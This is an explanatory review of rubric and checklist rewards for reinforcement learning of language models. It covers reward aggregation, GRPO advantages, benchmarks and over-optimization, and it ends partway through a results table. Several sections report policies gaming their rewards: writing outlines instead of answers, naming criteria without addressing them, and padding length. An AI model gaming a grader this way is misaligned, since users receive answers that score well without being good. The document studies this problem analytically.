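# Rubrics as Rewards: When Checklist Scores Bring Language Models Closer to Human Preferences and When Progress Stops

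## How a checklist becomes a training reward

Rubric rewards are used to train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers no program can check. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each one, and shifts toward the kinds of responses that scored higher. With a rubric reward, a second language model, the judge, sets that number by grading the response against a list of weighted criteria, usually one written for that prompt. Researchers call the list a rubric or a checklist, and they call the model being trained the policy.

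A checklist can supply a training reward for tasks that a program cannot check automatically. In mathematics, a program can compare a model's final answer with the known one, and in programming, it can run the model's code against tests. Training on these signals, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has worked well in both fields. Medical advice, essays and most chat have no comparable check. A good reply to a worried patient has to be accurate, complete, safe and considerate, and two good replies may share almost no wording. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call this lack of automatic checks the verification gap in their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*.

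Developers already had ways to score such answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which one a person would pick. The model's score then serves as the reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, object that these models need large volumes of comparisons and tend to rely too heavily on length and formatting. A cheaper method is to have a judge give an overall score, say from 1 to 10, without any criteria. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels for harmful output with a short list of written principles, but a general principle such as avoiding harm doesn't specify the right dose for a given patient.

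Rubrics come from education. According to the survey *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), itemized marking was meant to curb the halo effect, the tendency of one strong impression to colour a whole grade. Chen and colleagues distinguish holistic grading (one judgment of the whole), analytic grading (separate scores for separate dimensions) and atomic grading (a yes-or-no judgment on each criterion). Most of the rewards discussed below use atomic criteria.

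### The training loop

Gunjal and colleagues, for example, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 scientific ones.

Before training, a stronger model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) used a reference answer to write a rubric for each question. It was instructed to write 7 to 20 criteria, each understandable on its own and marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum. In one published example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The rubric's seven criteria include recommending about 150 milliequivalents (essential), showing the arithmetic that leads to a full correction of 780 (important) and noting that a base deficit of −40 indicates severe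 acidosis (optional).

Training then repeated the same cycle 300 times. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, with enough randomness in the sampling for them to differ. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded each response using the rubric, and the result became a single reward. An update rule then made the higher-scoring responses more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable, and the updated policy generated responses to the next prompts.

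The policy never sees the rubric. It receives only one number per response, which doesn't show which criterion it missed. The rubric was written before training began, from the question and one good answer, so its author could not see the mistakes the policy would later make.

### From verdicts to a single number

Suppose a rubric has k criteria. Criterion j has weight wⱼ, and the judge's verdict cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues define the reward for a response y to a prompt x as a weighted average:

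r(x, y) = [w₁c₁(x, y) + … + wₖcₖ(x, y)] / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

When the weights are positive, the reward ranges from 0 to 1. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches the known answer, the formula reduces to the ordinary verifiable reward, so that older method is a special case of this one.

They call this explicit aggregation, and they set the weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. The pitfall weight makes sense only if the criterion describes avoiding the pitfall, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so that a yes earns points. The example rubric instead words its pitfall as a fault (the response "does not mention the risks" of overcorrection) and gives it a weight of −1. With those weights in the formula, a faultless response would score 22 points out of 21. Positive phrasing avoids this problem,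 but mixing the two conventions rewards the fault.

In implicit aggregation, the judge combines the criteria itself. It receives the whole rubric, with the category labels, and returns one integer from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. Developers don't have to choose numerical weights, and the judge can consider how the criteria affect one another. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results with this method. However, *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* notes that developers cannot inspect the verdicts on single criteria or adjust their weights, and that the order of the criteria may affect the grade. Explicit aggregation lets developers do both, but it takes more computation as the number of criteria grows, and a plain sum treats the criteria as independent when they often are not. In the acidosis rubric, for example, one sentence explaining that a partial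 correction avoids the dangers of overcorrection would be rewarded twice, once for satisfying an important criterion and once for avoiding the pitfall.

A sum also lets minor merits make up for a major failing. With weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, a response that misses the essential criterion but meets the other three scores 1.9, the same as one that only meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall. Some developers therefore add rules about how the criteria combine. The survey describes rewards that are given only if a response meets every criterion, and others that grade the reasoning only after the response passes a check on its facts. These rules are also written by hand, and they cover only the interactions their designers thought of.

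### From rewards to an update

The usual update rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the subject, first appeared in DeepSeek's work on mathematics. Earlier methods trained an additional network to estimate how good a response to expect for a given prompt. GRPO uses the other responses to the same prompt for that purpose, which is why it needs many of them. Each response receives an advantage:

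advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the version used below, which computes the standard deviation by dividing by the number of responses. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response has the same advantage. The rule multiplies that advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and it clips the ratio to limit how far a single update can move the policy. Standard implementations also add a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

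The acidosis rubric, cut down to four criteria, shows the arithmetic. The criteria are the right dose (essential, 1.0), the calculation (important, 0.7), the remark about severity (optional, 0.3) and a warning about overcorrection, whose omission is the pitfall (0.9). They total 2.9 points. In this example, the policy writes four responses.

| Response | What it contains | Points | Reward | Advantage |
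|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dose, calculation, warning | 2.6 | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| B | dose, warning | 1.9 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| C | dose, calculation, severity | 2.0 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| D | dose only | 1.0 | 0.34 | −1.53 |

The mean reward is about 0.65 and the standard deviation about 0.20. For response A, that gives (0.90 − 0.65) / 0.20, or 1.27 when calculated from the unrounded values. The update pushes the model strongly toward A and away from D, and leaves the probability of B almost unchanged. It also favours C, which shows its working, over B, which warns of a danger. A physician might disagree with that ranking, and the procedure doesn't check whether the weights behind it are right.

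Dividing every reward in the group by 2.9 does not change these advantages, because it shrinks the deviations from the group mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, which cancels. Normalization makes rewards comparable across prompts, as Gunjal and colleagues intend, but under this form of GRPO only the relative sizes of the weights within a rubric affect the update.

The RLHF book points out a drawback of dividing by the standard deviation: it inflates the advantages on prompts where the rewards differ little. If response A is grouped with three responses that meet all four criteria, it still earns 0.90, but its advantage is now −1.73, lower than D's above, even though D missed three criteria. One response that scores below three equal ones always gets −1.73, whether it misses the dose or the remark about severity. So if the judge makes a single mistake on an optional criterion,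 that mistake can set the direction of the update for that prompt. If all the responses earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them, a state known as saturation.

### Ways of measuring preference

A rising reward shows that the policy is getting better at satisfying the judge and the rubric, but people may not like its answers better. Researchers measure human preference, or a proxy for it, separately and in several ways.

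The most direct way to measure human preference is to show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. This is slow and expensive, especially when the difference is small and takes many judgments to detect. Most studies therefore use a strong language model to compare the responses. AlpacaEval, as *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, reports a win rate, which is the fraction of prompts on which a model such as GPT-4 picks the tested model's output over that of a fixed reference model. Its designers checked the automatic judge against 20,000 human annotations. Arena-Hard is another model-judged benchmark for open-ended chat.

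Such win rates depend on the judge's biases, the best known of which is toward longer answers, so a model can raise its AlpacaEval score by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this. Across 38 models, the correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07 for the difference). This is good evidence that the benchmark can rank a varied set of models roughly as visitors would, but weaker evidence that it can compare one small model before and after training, because the two versions may differ far less than the models in that set, and in ways the judge is biased toward.

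A third kind of test evaluates only the grader, not the policy. RewardBench measures how often a reward model or judge picks the better of two responses when the better one is known. RewardBench 2 uses harder examples and more than two candidates. Accuracy on such tests can carry over to training. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models which more often preferred a concise good answer to a wordy bad one produced policies whose win rates depended less on length. But the value of these tests depends heavily on where the pairs come from. Gunjal and colleagues report that rubrics bring judges closer to "human preferences", based on 3,027 pairs in which a clinician had approved one answer and the other was a copy that a language model had deliberately made worse. Human screeners confirmed that the copies were worse. The test measures whether a judge notices deliberately added flaws, which is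 easier to define than a choice between two genuine attempts. It includes no human preferences between two answers from a trained policy.

Rubric benchmarks apply the checklist to the finished model. HealthBench, the most prominent in this literature, has 5,000 health conversations and some 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, and a language model does the grading. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, 262 physicians with experience practising across 60 countries helped develop it, and it covers seven themes and five axes of evaluation. The survey also notes that a good average score can hide unreliable behaviour in emergencies.

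HealthBench draws on expert judgment about what an answer should contain, but its scores don't measure preference, because the judge grades each response alone instead of choosing between two. Flaws such as needless length, a patronizing tone or a muddled order lower the score only if a criterion covers them. The test also has the same format as the training, so a policy that has learned to satisfy criteria will do well on it even if readers find its answers no better. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards during training and graded the trained policies. The reported gain of up to 31 percent on HealthBench over training on a judge's overall score is therefore a gain in rubric score, as graded by the same judge used in training. A higher score from a stronger judge that had no part in training would be better evidence of human preference, and a blind choice by human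 readers would be better still, though all three kinds of result are often called "alignment with human preferences".

### Over-optimization

The gap between a reward and what it is meant to measure tends to grow during training. The standard demonstration, which predates rubric rewards, is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They studied how true quality changes as a policy trains against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

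The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, the pattern now known as over-optimization. Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the trained policy and the starting one. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

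where α and β are constants fitted to each set-up. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1. The gain is back to nothing at log d = α/β, which is about 2.7 times as far from the start. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, while a larger policy did not over-optimize more. In their runs a penalty on divergence worked like stopping early: it bought no more gold score for a given distance travelled. Random error in the proxy could not by itself account for the decline, either. Under simple assumptions about the noise, selecting on a noisy score wastes effort but still raises the true value, so a falling gold score points to something worse, such as responses of a kind that the proxy systematically overrates.

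Later work has tied the limit to the amount of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive and test a law in which the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K, the permitted divergence, and log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to build the proxy. Their gold standard was again a model, this time with 70 billion parameters. If the law holds, collecting more labels is a discouragingly slow way to raise the limit, since doubling a gain limited by data requires raising M to its fourth power.

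Neither formula carries over directly to rubrics, because a rubric graded by an off-the-shelf judge has no M and was not fitted to comparisons from a gold model. A rubric is still a stand-in for what people want, however, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list rubric grading among the settings in which a policy can exploit its evaluator's blind spots. They use "reward hacking" for the general failure in which the reward goes up while the quality it should track goes down. Rubric researchers did adopt the experimental design of Gao and colleagues. They train against one grader, keep a stronger one out of training, and look for the point at which the two graders' scores diverge. In most studies the outside grader, or reference judge, is another language model, so it can share the training judge's errors.

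Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is for rubrics and where it starts. The most optimistic think rubrics are better rewards than reward models or overall scores, because explicit criteria leave a judge less room for error. Others think this depends on where the criteria come from. They argue that a rubric written from the question alone lists what any competent answer contains, so useful criteria have to come from comparing answers and asking what makes one better. The most sceptical think a fixed rubric, even a good one, fails under sustained training because its criteria do not adapt as the policy changes.

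## The case for checklists over single scores and reward models

A judge that gives an overall score has to work out what matters in each answer. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that this erodes an advantage reinforcement learning depends on, which is that checking an answer is easier than writing one. Specific questions make checking easy again. In one of their examples, a user wants "Hello how are you doing?" translated into Spanish. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, gave 100 points out of 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of fragments in several languages. When asked whether the text was in Spanish and whether it translated the sentence accurately and completely, the same judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

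Viswanathan and colleagues' complaint about reward models is different: the models aren't told which qualities to look for, and their scores can differ for no apparent reason. The researchers show two acceptable sentences about forests, both containing the word "dense". Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (Skywork for short), a reward model that ranked fourth on RewardBench at the time, scored them 33.1 and 8.0. With a checklist, the judge scored them 97.3 and 96.6. These cases are hand-picked, so they illustrate the argument more than they support it.

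Writing a new list for every instruction also lets developers cover requirements that no general principle mentions. Viswanathan and colleagues define a checklist as a set of yes-or-no questions such that a response is acceptable if and only if every answer is yes. Under this definition, the list must include most of what makes a response to that instruction good. They then relax this standard by scoring responses with a weighted average, so a response can fail an item and still score well.

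Finally, people can read a checklist and correct it. Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues did their work, contrasts checklists with the "opaque reward functions" of reinforcement learning from human feedback. It wants experts to write criteria instead of labelling pairs of answers. In the experiments below, however, language models wrote nearly all the criteria used in training.

### The first test: Rubrics as Rewards

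Gunjal and colleagues tested five rewards in the training loop described above. For the first, the judge gave each response an overall score. For the second, it scored the response by comparing it with a reference answer. The third used the same generic list for every prompt. The last two used prompt-specific rubrics, one with explicit aggregation (a weighted sum) and one with implicit aggregation (a single grade from a judge that saw the whole rubric).

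The single grade produced the gain of up to 31 percent on HealthBench mentioned above. Gunjal and colleagues, who presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, also report a 7 percent gain over the plain overall score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Both gains are relative. Scale AI's own article reports a 28 percent gain on HealthBench, from 0.2489 to 0.3194, or about seven points on a 100-point scale.

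The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but harder to dismiss, because the scoring hardly depends on a judge. A program compares the chosen option with the answer key, and a language model is used only when the program cannot find the choice. Rubric training therefore improved something besides the judge's ratings, although picking the right option is very different from writing an answer that people prefer.

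The comparison with the overall score also favours the rubrics because the model that wrote them had seen a reference answer, while the judge giving the overall score had not. An ablation (an experiment that removes or swaps one component at a time) separates the effect of the reference answer from that of the checklist. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others, with a language model again grading the answers against HealthBench's criteria. The policy trained with the overall score scored 23.9 percent. Showing the judge a reference answer raised that to 31.7 percent without a checklist, and rubrics written from reference answers reached 35.9 percent. The reference answer alone therefore accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the plain score and the best rubrics.

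Rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 percent. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" scoring against a reference, but the margin is 0.3 points, and they give no confidence intervals for these scores. The paper also reports two different scores, 35.9 and 37.2 percent, for rubrics that o3-mini wrote with reference answers, in what seems to be nearly the same set-up. If repeated runs can differ by a point, the weakest rubrics and reference scoring are tied. The best rubrics' 4.2-point advantage over reference scoring is more likely to be real.

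For the same reason, it would be unwise to read much into the 34.8 percent result for human-written rubrics, which is 1.1 points below the result for synthetic ones. It is still surprising, because physicians wrote the criteria used in the test, so one might expect training on human-written criteria to have an edge.

The comparison between 32.0 and 23.9 percent favours the proponents most, because neither the rubric's author nor the judge had a reference answer. Rubrics also seem to make a judge more useful even when the model writing them is not very capable. In a further experiment without references, rubrics by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2 percent, and rubrics by Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model about as large as the policy, led to 31.9 percent. Some of the gain may still come from HealthBench being a checklist itself.

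Some parts of the rubric mattered less than their designers expected. Policies trained only on the essential criteria scored 34.9 percent, compared with 37.2 percent for the full rubrics, which suggests that breadth helps. But removing the essential and optional labels raised the score to 38.8 percent, and removing the pitfall criteria left it at 37.2 percent. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the pitfall criteria were poor because a policy's typical mistakes are hard to foresee.

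Their best method also fits the argument for separate questions rather poorly. The judge gave one grade for the whole response, much as in the baseline, but was also given the criteria. The improvement therefore came from telling the judge what to look for. Judging each criterion separately and adding up the verdicts did worse, and Gunjal and colleagues call such fixed sums brittle.

They also claim that rubrics help small judges most, but the evidence is uneven. They trained policies with four different judges, with and without rubrics. Rubrics added 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter judge, 0.1 with a 14-billion one, 0.8 with a 32-billion one and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. The smallest judge gained most, but the gain did not keep shrinking as judges got larger.

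The generic list contained four criteria: the response is correct, answers every essential part of the question, is concise, and meets the user's practical needs. It did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics, which Gunjal and colleagues attribute to its not stating what each question requires. In the acidosis example, a judge given the criterion "contains correct information" must already know the right dose, whereas the specific rubric states it. The generic list may also have done worse because four equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow only five different rewards. Many of the 16 responses to a prompt will therefore tie, which makes saturation more likely. The gap between the generic list and the best rubric method doesn't isolate the effect of specific criteria, because the generic verdicts were summed and the best method used a single grade.

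### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues tested the claim about reward models directly. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. In the version they recommend, called candidate-based, four smaller models first attempt the instruction. The larger model then reads the attempts, lists the ways a response could fail, and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100.

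The model to be improved, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two responses to each instruction. The judge graded each response from 0 to 100 on every checklist item, repeating this 25 times and averaging the grades to reduce noise. Language models are bad at checks such as counting letters, so when a short program could check an item exactly, Viswanathan and colleagues averaged the program's result with the judge's grade. On FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, the model trained with both scored 75.3, compared with 73.8 without the programs and 73.6 without the judge. The grading took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors. Using five grades per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and kept much of the benefit.

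The weighted average of the grades decided which response in each pair was better. Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40 percent of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one and generates no new responses. Because the checklist only had to rank existing pairs, the policy had less opportunity to over-optimize than it would under GRPO. The experiment is therefore limited evidence about rubric rewards in reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO.

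They then repeated the procedure, ranking the pairs instead with each of two reward models (Skywork and the smaller ArmoRM) and with an overall score from the same 72-billion-parameter judge. The overall score used a nearly identical prompt and the same 25 samples, so the checklist is the main difference between this baseline and the checklist method.

| How the pairs were ranked | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
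|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Overall score, same judge | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| ArmoRM | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Skywork | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| Checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 |

The FollowBench score is the percentage of responses that meet every constraint, averaged over five difficulty levels. The InFoBench score is the percentage of individual requirements met. Language models do most of the grading on both. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval are the model-judged win rates introduced above.

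The case for checklists over a single overall score looks strong. Training on the judge's unaided score left the policy worse than the starting model in every column, and adding the checklist reversed that. But much of the gain on FollowBench came from how the checklists were written. When the 72-billion-parameter model wrote them from the instruction alone, the trained policy scored 72.8, so 2.5 of the 3.9 points gained depended on looking at attempted answers before writing the checklists.

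Checklists do less well against reward models. Training with Skywork gave a score of 44.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 36.2 for checklists. Length explains some of this gap, since correcting for it cuts Skywork's lead from 8.6 points to 4.4. But the same correction also cuts the checklists' gain over the starting model to 0.9 points and puts even ArmoRM slightly ahead of them. Skywork also leads on Arena-Hard, by half a point, or by about two points once the benchmark corrects for style. Both reward models agree with labelled preferences more often than the checklist scores do.

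Training with Skywork made the policy worse on FollowBench, and the results by constraint type suggest why. Scores for format and style rose slightly. Scores for content constraints, which narrow what an open-ended answer has to discuss, fell from 60.0 to 52.8 with Skywork but rose to 66.4 with checklist training. A typical prompt asks how recent economic data might affect the Federal Reserve's interest rate decision, considering inflation over the same period. A reward model comparing two fluent essays may prefer the better-written one even if it omits inflation. A checklist includes an item for inflation, so an essay that omits it loses points.

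AlpacaEval, by contrast, contains many everyday requests with few explicit conditions, and its judge compares whole answers, including qualities that nobody thought to write down. A checklist adds little when an instruction contains few conditions to extract, whereas a reward model trained on many human choices has learned at least some of what makes an answer generally appealing. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for instructions with many conditions but not for general appeal. Of the two, general appeal is closer to what most people mean by preference, although a person who asked about inflation would presumably also prefer the essay that mentions it.

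The benefit of checklists also depends on the starting model. Viswanathan and colleagues stress that checklist training improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five of their benchmarks (the fifth is IFEval, whose instructions a program can check). But when they started from the base model, which has had no instruction training, checklist training scored 51.7 on FollowBench, lower than the 55.8 from training the model to imitate WildChat answers.

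### Overviews instead of answers

In early experiments, models trained for checklist completion sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. Such an overview could still score well. Suppose a user asks for an essay, and a checklist item is whether the text covers three causes of a war. An outline that names the three causes can pass, because a judge that looks at one item at a time doesn't check whether the outline is an essay.

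Viswanathan and colleagues fixed this by adding one universal criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. The criterion is that the response directly addresses the request, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context. They note that an earlier group had a similar problem and added three hand-picked instructions to its reward model.

The fix gives some support to fixed principles, which proponents of checklists object to because no short list can cover every instruction. The instruction-specific list needed a fixed principle to cover what it had left out. A weighted average also dilutes the universal criterion. One of the published checklists has five items with weights adding up to 420. The universal criterion brings the total to 520, so a response that fails it completely and meets everything else still scores about 81 percent. The criterion's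 weight may be enough for DPO, where it only has to change which of two responses scores higher. With GRPO, the criterion would be one term in a sum, and a policy could offset a low score on it with higher scores on other items.

### Does the advantage hold with newer models?

Several groups have since trained newer policies on rubric rewards and found the same basic effect. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) reused the medical and scientific rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues to train Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, with five different judges. On the English part of HealthBench, graded by GPT-4o-mini, the untrained model scored 0.257 and the trained ones scored between 0.296 and 0.339. These runs confirm that training on rubrics raises rubric scores. Because every judge saw the rubric, they do not show whether an overall score would have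 done as well.

The answers also became much longer. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, the untrained model averaged about 1,600 characters, and the trained ones between roughly 3,000 and 4,700. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b as judge hit the length limit on 97 percent of these prompts and scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266, although the same policy had scored 0.322 with a generous limit. Better scores did not require longer answers, however. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, a length penalty cut the average length by more than half, and the score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314.

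Training with rubrics need not make answers longer if the criteria are well chosen. *Autorubric* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 320 prompts with expert-written criteria for following complex instructions, and a Gemini model graded the responses. The number of held-out responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and the average length fell by a third. The training score peaked in the third pass through the data and then declined.

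Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, come closest to rerunning the original comparison. They had a language model turn web documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a reference answer and a rubric averaging 11 criteria. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on the same questions under four rewards, with Qwen3-32B as the training judge. A program checks the answers on IFEval, and language models grade those on HealthBench and WritingBench.

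| Reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 44.43 | 38.84 | 34.20 | 49.53 |
| Comparison with reference answer | 50.13 | 37.12 | 10.54 | 46.25 |
| Generic rubric | 45.97 | 39.19 | 45.66 | 51.79 |
| Prompt-specific rubric | 41.45 | 38.24 | 54.88 | 52.69 |

Prompt-specific rubrics have the best average, but their lead comes entirely from IFEval. Across the other six benchmarks, the generic rubric averages 52.8, the prompt-specific one 52.3 and the overall score 52.1. Li and colleagues nevertheless present the best average as evidence that prompt-specific rubrics are more robust across tasks. On HealthBench, where Gunjal and colleagues had found their largest gain, prompt-specific rubrics come last, three points behind an overall score with no criteria and nearly nine behind a comparison with a reference answer.

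This is not quite a failed replication, because the two experiments differ in ways that could matter. Only about 14 percent of the ARES questions concern medicine, whereas Gunjal and colleagues trained their HealthBench policies only on medical questions. Li and colleagues also summed the weighted grades, while the best results in the earlier paper came from a single grade over the whole rubric. Even so, the ARES results agree fairly well with the checklist experiment on WildChat. In both, prompt-specific criteria help most when the prompt sets explicit conditions, and the alternatives do as well or better when an answer has to be good in general.

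The summing may be the more serious of these differences. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes medical training of Qwen3-4B in which a small Doubao model checked each criterion separately and the weighted verdicts were added up. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no part in the training, then graded Qwen3-4B on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria written for each example, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set, agreed on by physicians, that covers whether the response gets the main decision right for the user.

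The proposed explanation is that summing item scores rewards an easy item as much as a hard one of equal weight. The researchers checked this without any training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The reward therefore gives a policy little incentive to work on that recommendation.

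When the judge instead gave each response a single overall grade against the same list, training recovered nearly 40 percent of the lost score on the physicians' criteria. That supports the preference of Gunjal and colleagues for a single grade, and it counts against the idea that checklists work because they produce separate verdicts. But a policy trained on the single grade still did much worse on those criteria than the model with no rubric training.

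## The case for drawing criteria from comparisons between answers

Some researchers would change how the rubric is written rather than how the verdicts are combined. A rubric written from the prompt alone can distinguish a bad answer from an adequate one, but two good answers may both meet every criterion and so receive the same reward. These researchers compare two answers, ask what makes one better, and add that to the rubric.

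Viswanathan and colleagues had already shown attempted answers to the checklist writer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that the attempts should be as good as possible, because a training reward most needs to be accurate about the best answers.

### Why mistakes about the best answers cost most

Zhang and colleagues support this with a theorem. They assume that training finds the best trade-off between a high reward and a small divergence from the base model. The resulting policy's probability for each response is then the base model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), up to a normalizing constant. Here r is the proxy reward, such as a rubric score, and β sets how strongly training penalizes divergence, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the base model.

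They express the true quality of a response as a number from 0 to 1 and assume that the base model's responses spread uniformly over that range. A function f converts true quality into the proxy reward. The proxy rewards must be uniform too, so f can put responses in the wrong order but cannot bunch their scores together. Under these assumptions, the trained policy's expected win rate against the base model is

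win rate = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) exp(u/β) du / [β(exp(1/β) − 1)]

In this formula, u is a proxy score and f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of a response with that score. The other factors give the density of that score under the trained policy. The divergence from the base model depends only on the distribution of proxy scores, which is the same for every permitted f, so proxies with different errors can be compared at the same divergence.

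At β = 0.2, the trained policy puts 92 percent of its probability on the half of the responses with the higher proxy scores. An error in that half therefore costs far more than an error in the other. The formula gives these win rates for three proxies, with the divergence in nats (units based on the natural logarithm):

| Proxy's ranking of responses | β = 0.2 (0.65 nats) | β = 0.1 (1.30 nats) |
|---|---|---|
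| Correct throughout | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Bottom half in reverse order | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Top half in reverse order | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Reversing the order of the bottom half of responses barely changes the win rate. When the top half is reversed, the win rate peaks at about 0.63 and then falls towards 0.5 as β shrinks, which is a simple example of over-optimization. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimization comes mainly from errors among high-quality responses. In their calculations, a proxy that orders the best 10 percent correctly and misgrades the rest still approaches the ideal win rate at moderate divergence.

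Assuming that true quality is uniformly distributed loses little generality, because a win rate depends only on the order of the responses, and any continuous quality score can be converted to a percentile. The same assumption about the proxy is harder to accept, because a rubric with a handful of criteria gives many responses the same score. The theorem excludes such ties, although they are a main reason for refining a rubric. It also assumes that the proxy depends only on true quality, so it doesn't cover a judge that prefers the longer of two equally good answers.

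The theorem also does not fully support the advice, because its formula gives the most weight to responses with high proxy scores, which are not necessarily good. Suppose a proxy gives its top scores to the worst tenth of responses and orders the rest correctly. The win rate is then 0.51 at β = 0.2 and 0.37 at β = 0.1, which is worse than the base model. Learning to tell excellent answers from merely great ones may do nothing about this error, which is typical of reward hacking. A proxy that only reverses the order of the best tenth does much less harm, since its win rate approaches 0.90 as β shrinks.

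### Refining a rubric with stronger answers

GPT-4.1 first writes yes-or-no criteria from the prompt alone and weights them from 1 to 3. Its instructions suggest that a model should fail about half of these criteria. Each round of refinement then scores the same pool of candidate answers with the current rubric and picks the top two. GPT-4.1 reads both answers and adds, rewrites, splits or deletes criteria so that the rubric distinguishes between them.

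The candidates come from stronger models because the base model rarely produces an excellent answer. (Online Rubrics Elicitation instead compares answers produced during training.) A reward model trained on another model's answers may learn to recognize that model's style. Zhang and colleagues expect criteria to avoid this problem because the criteria mention only aspects of an answer that affect its quality.

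In a published example, the prompt describes a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills and double vision. Both candidate answers diagnose a cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both score 18 out of 20. The refined rubric adds a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and another for noting that further cranial nerves may be affected. The scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

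But the lower-scoring answer had an advantage too, because it traced the infection to the tear sac, which explains the pain in the corner of the eye. The refined rubric gives it no extra credit for this. The refinement prompt doesn't show which answer people preferred, so the ranking depends on which differences GPT-4.1 treats as important.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini as the training judge. GPT-4.1 then chose between the trained model's answers and those of Qwen3-8B, the developer's own fully trained version of the same model. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the most varied set, they drew on 16 leading models. For the supervised fine-tuning baseline, they trained the policy to imitate two Gemini 2.5 Pro answers per prompt.

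| Training | Filtered general prompts | LMArena prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 4.1 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
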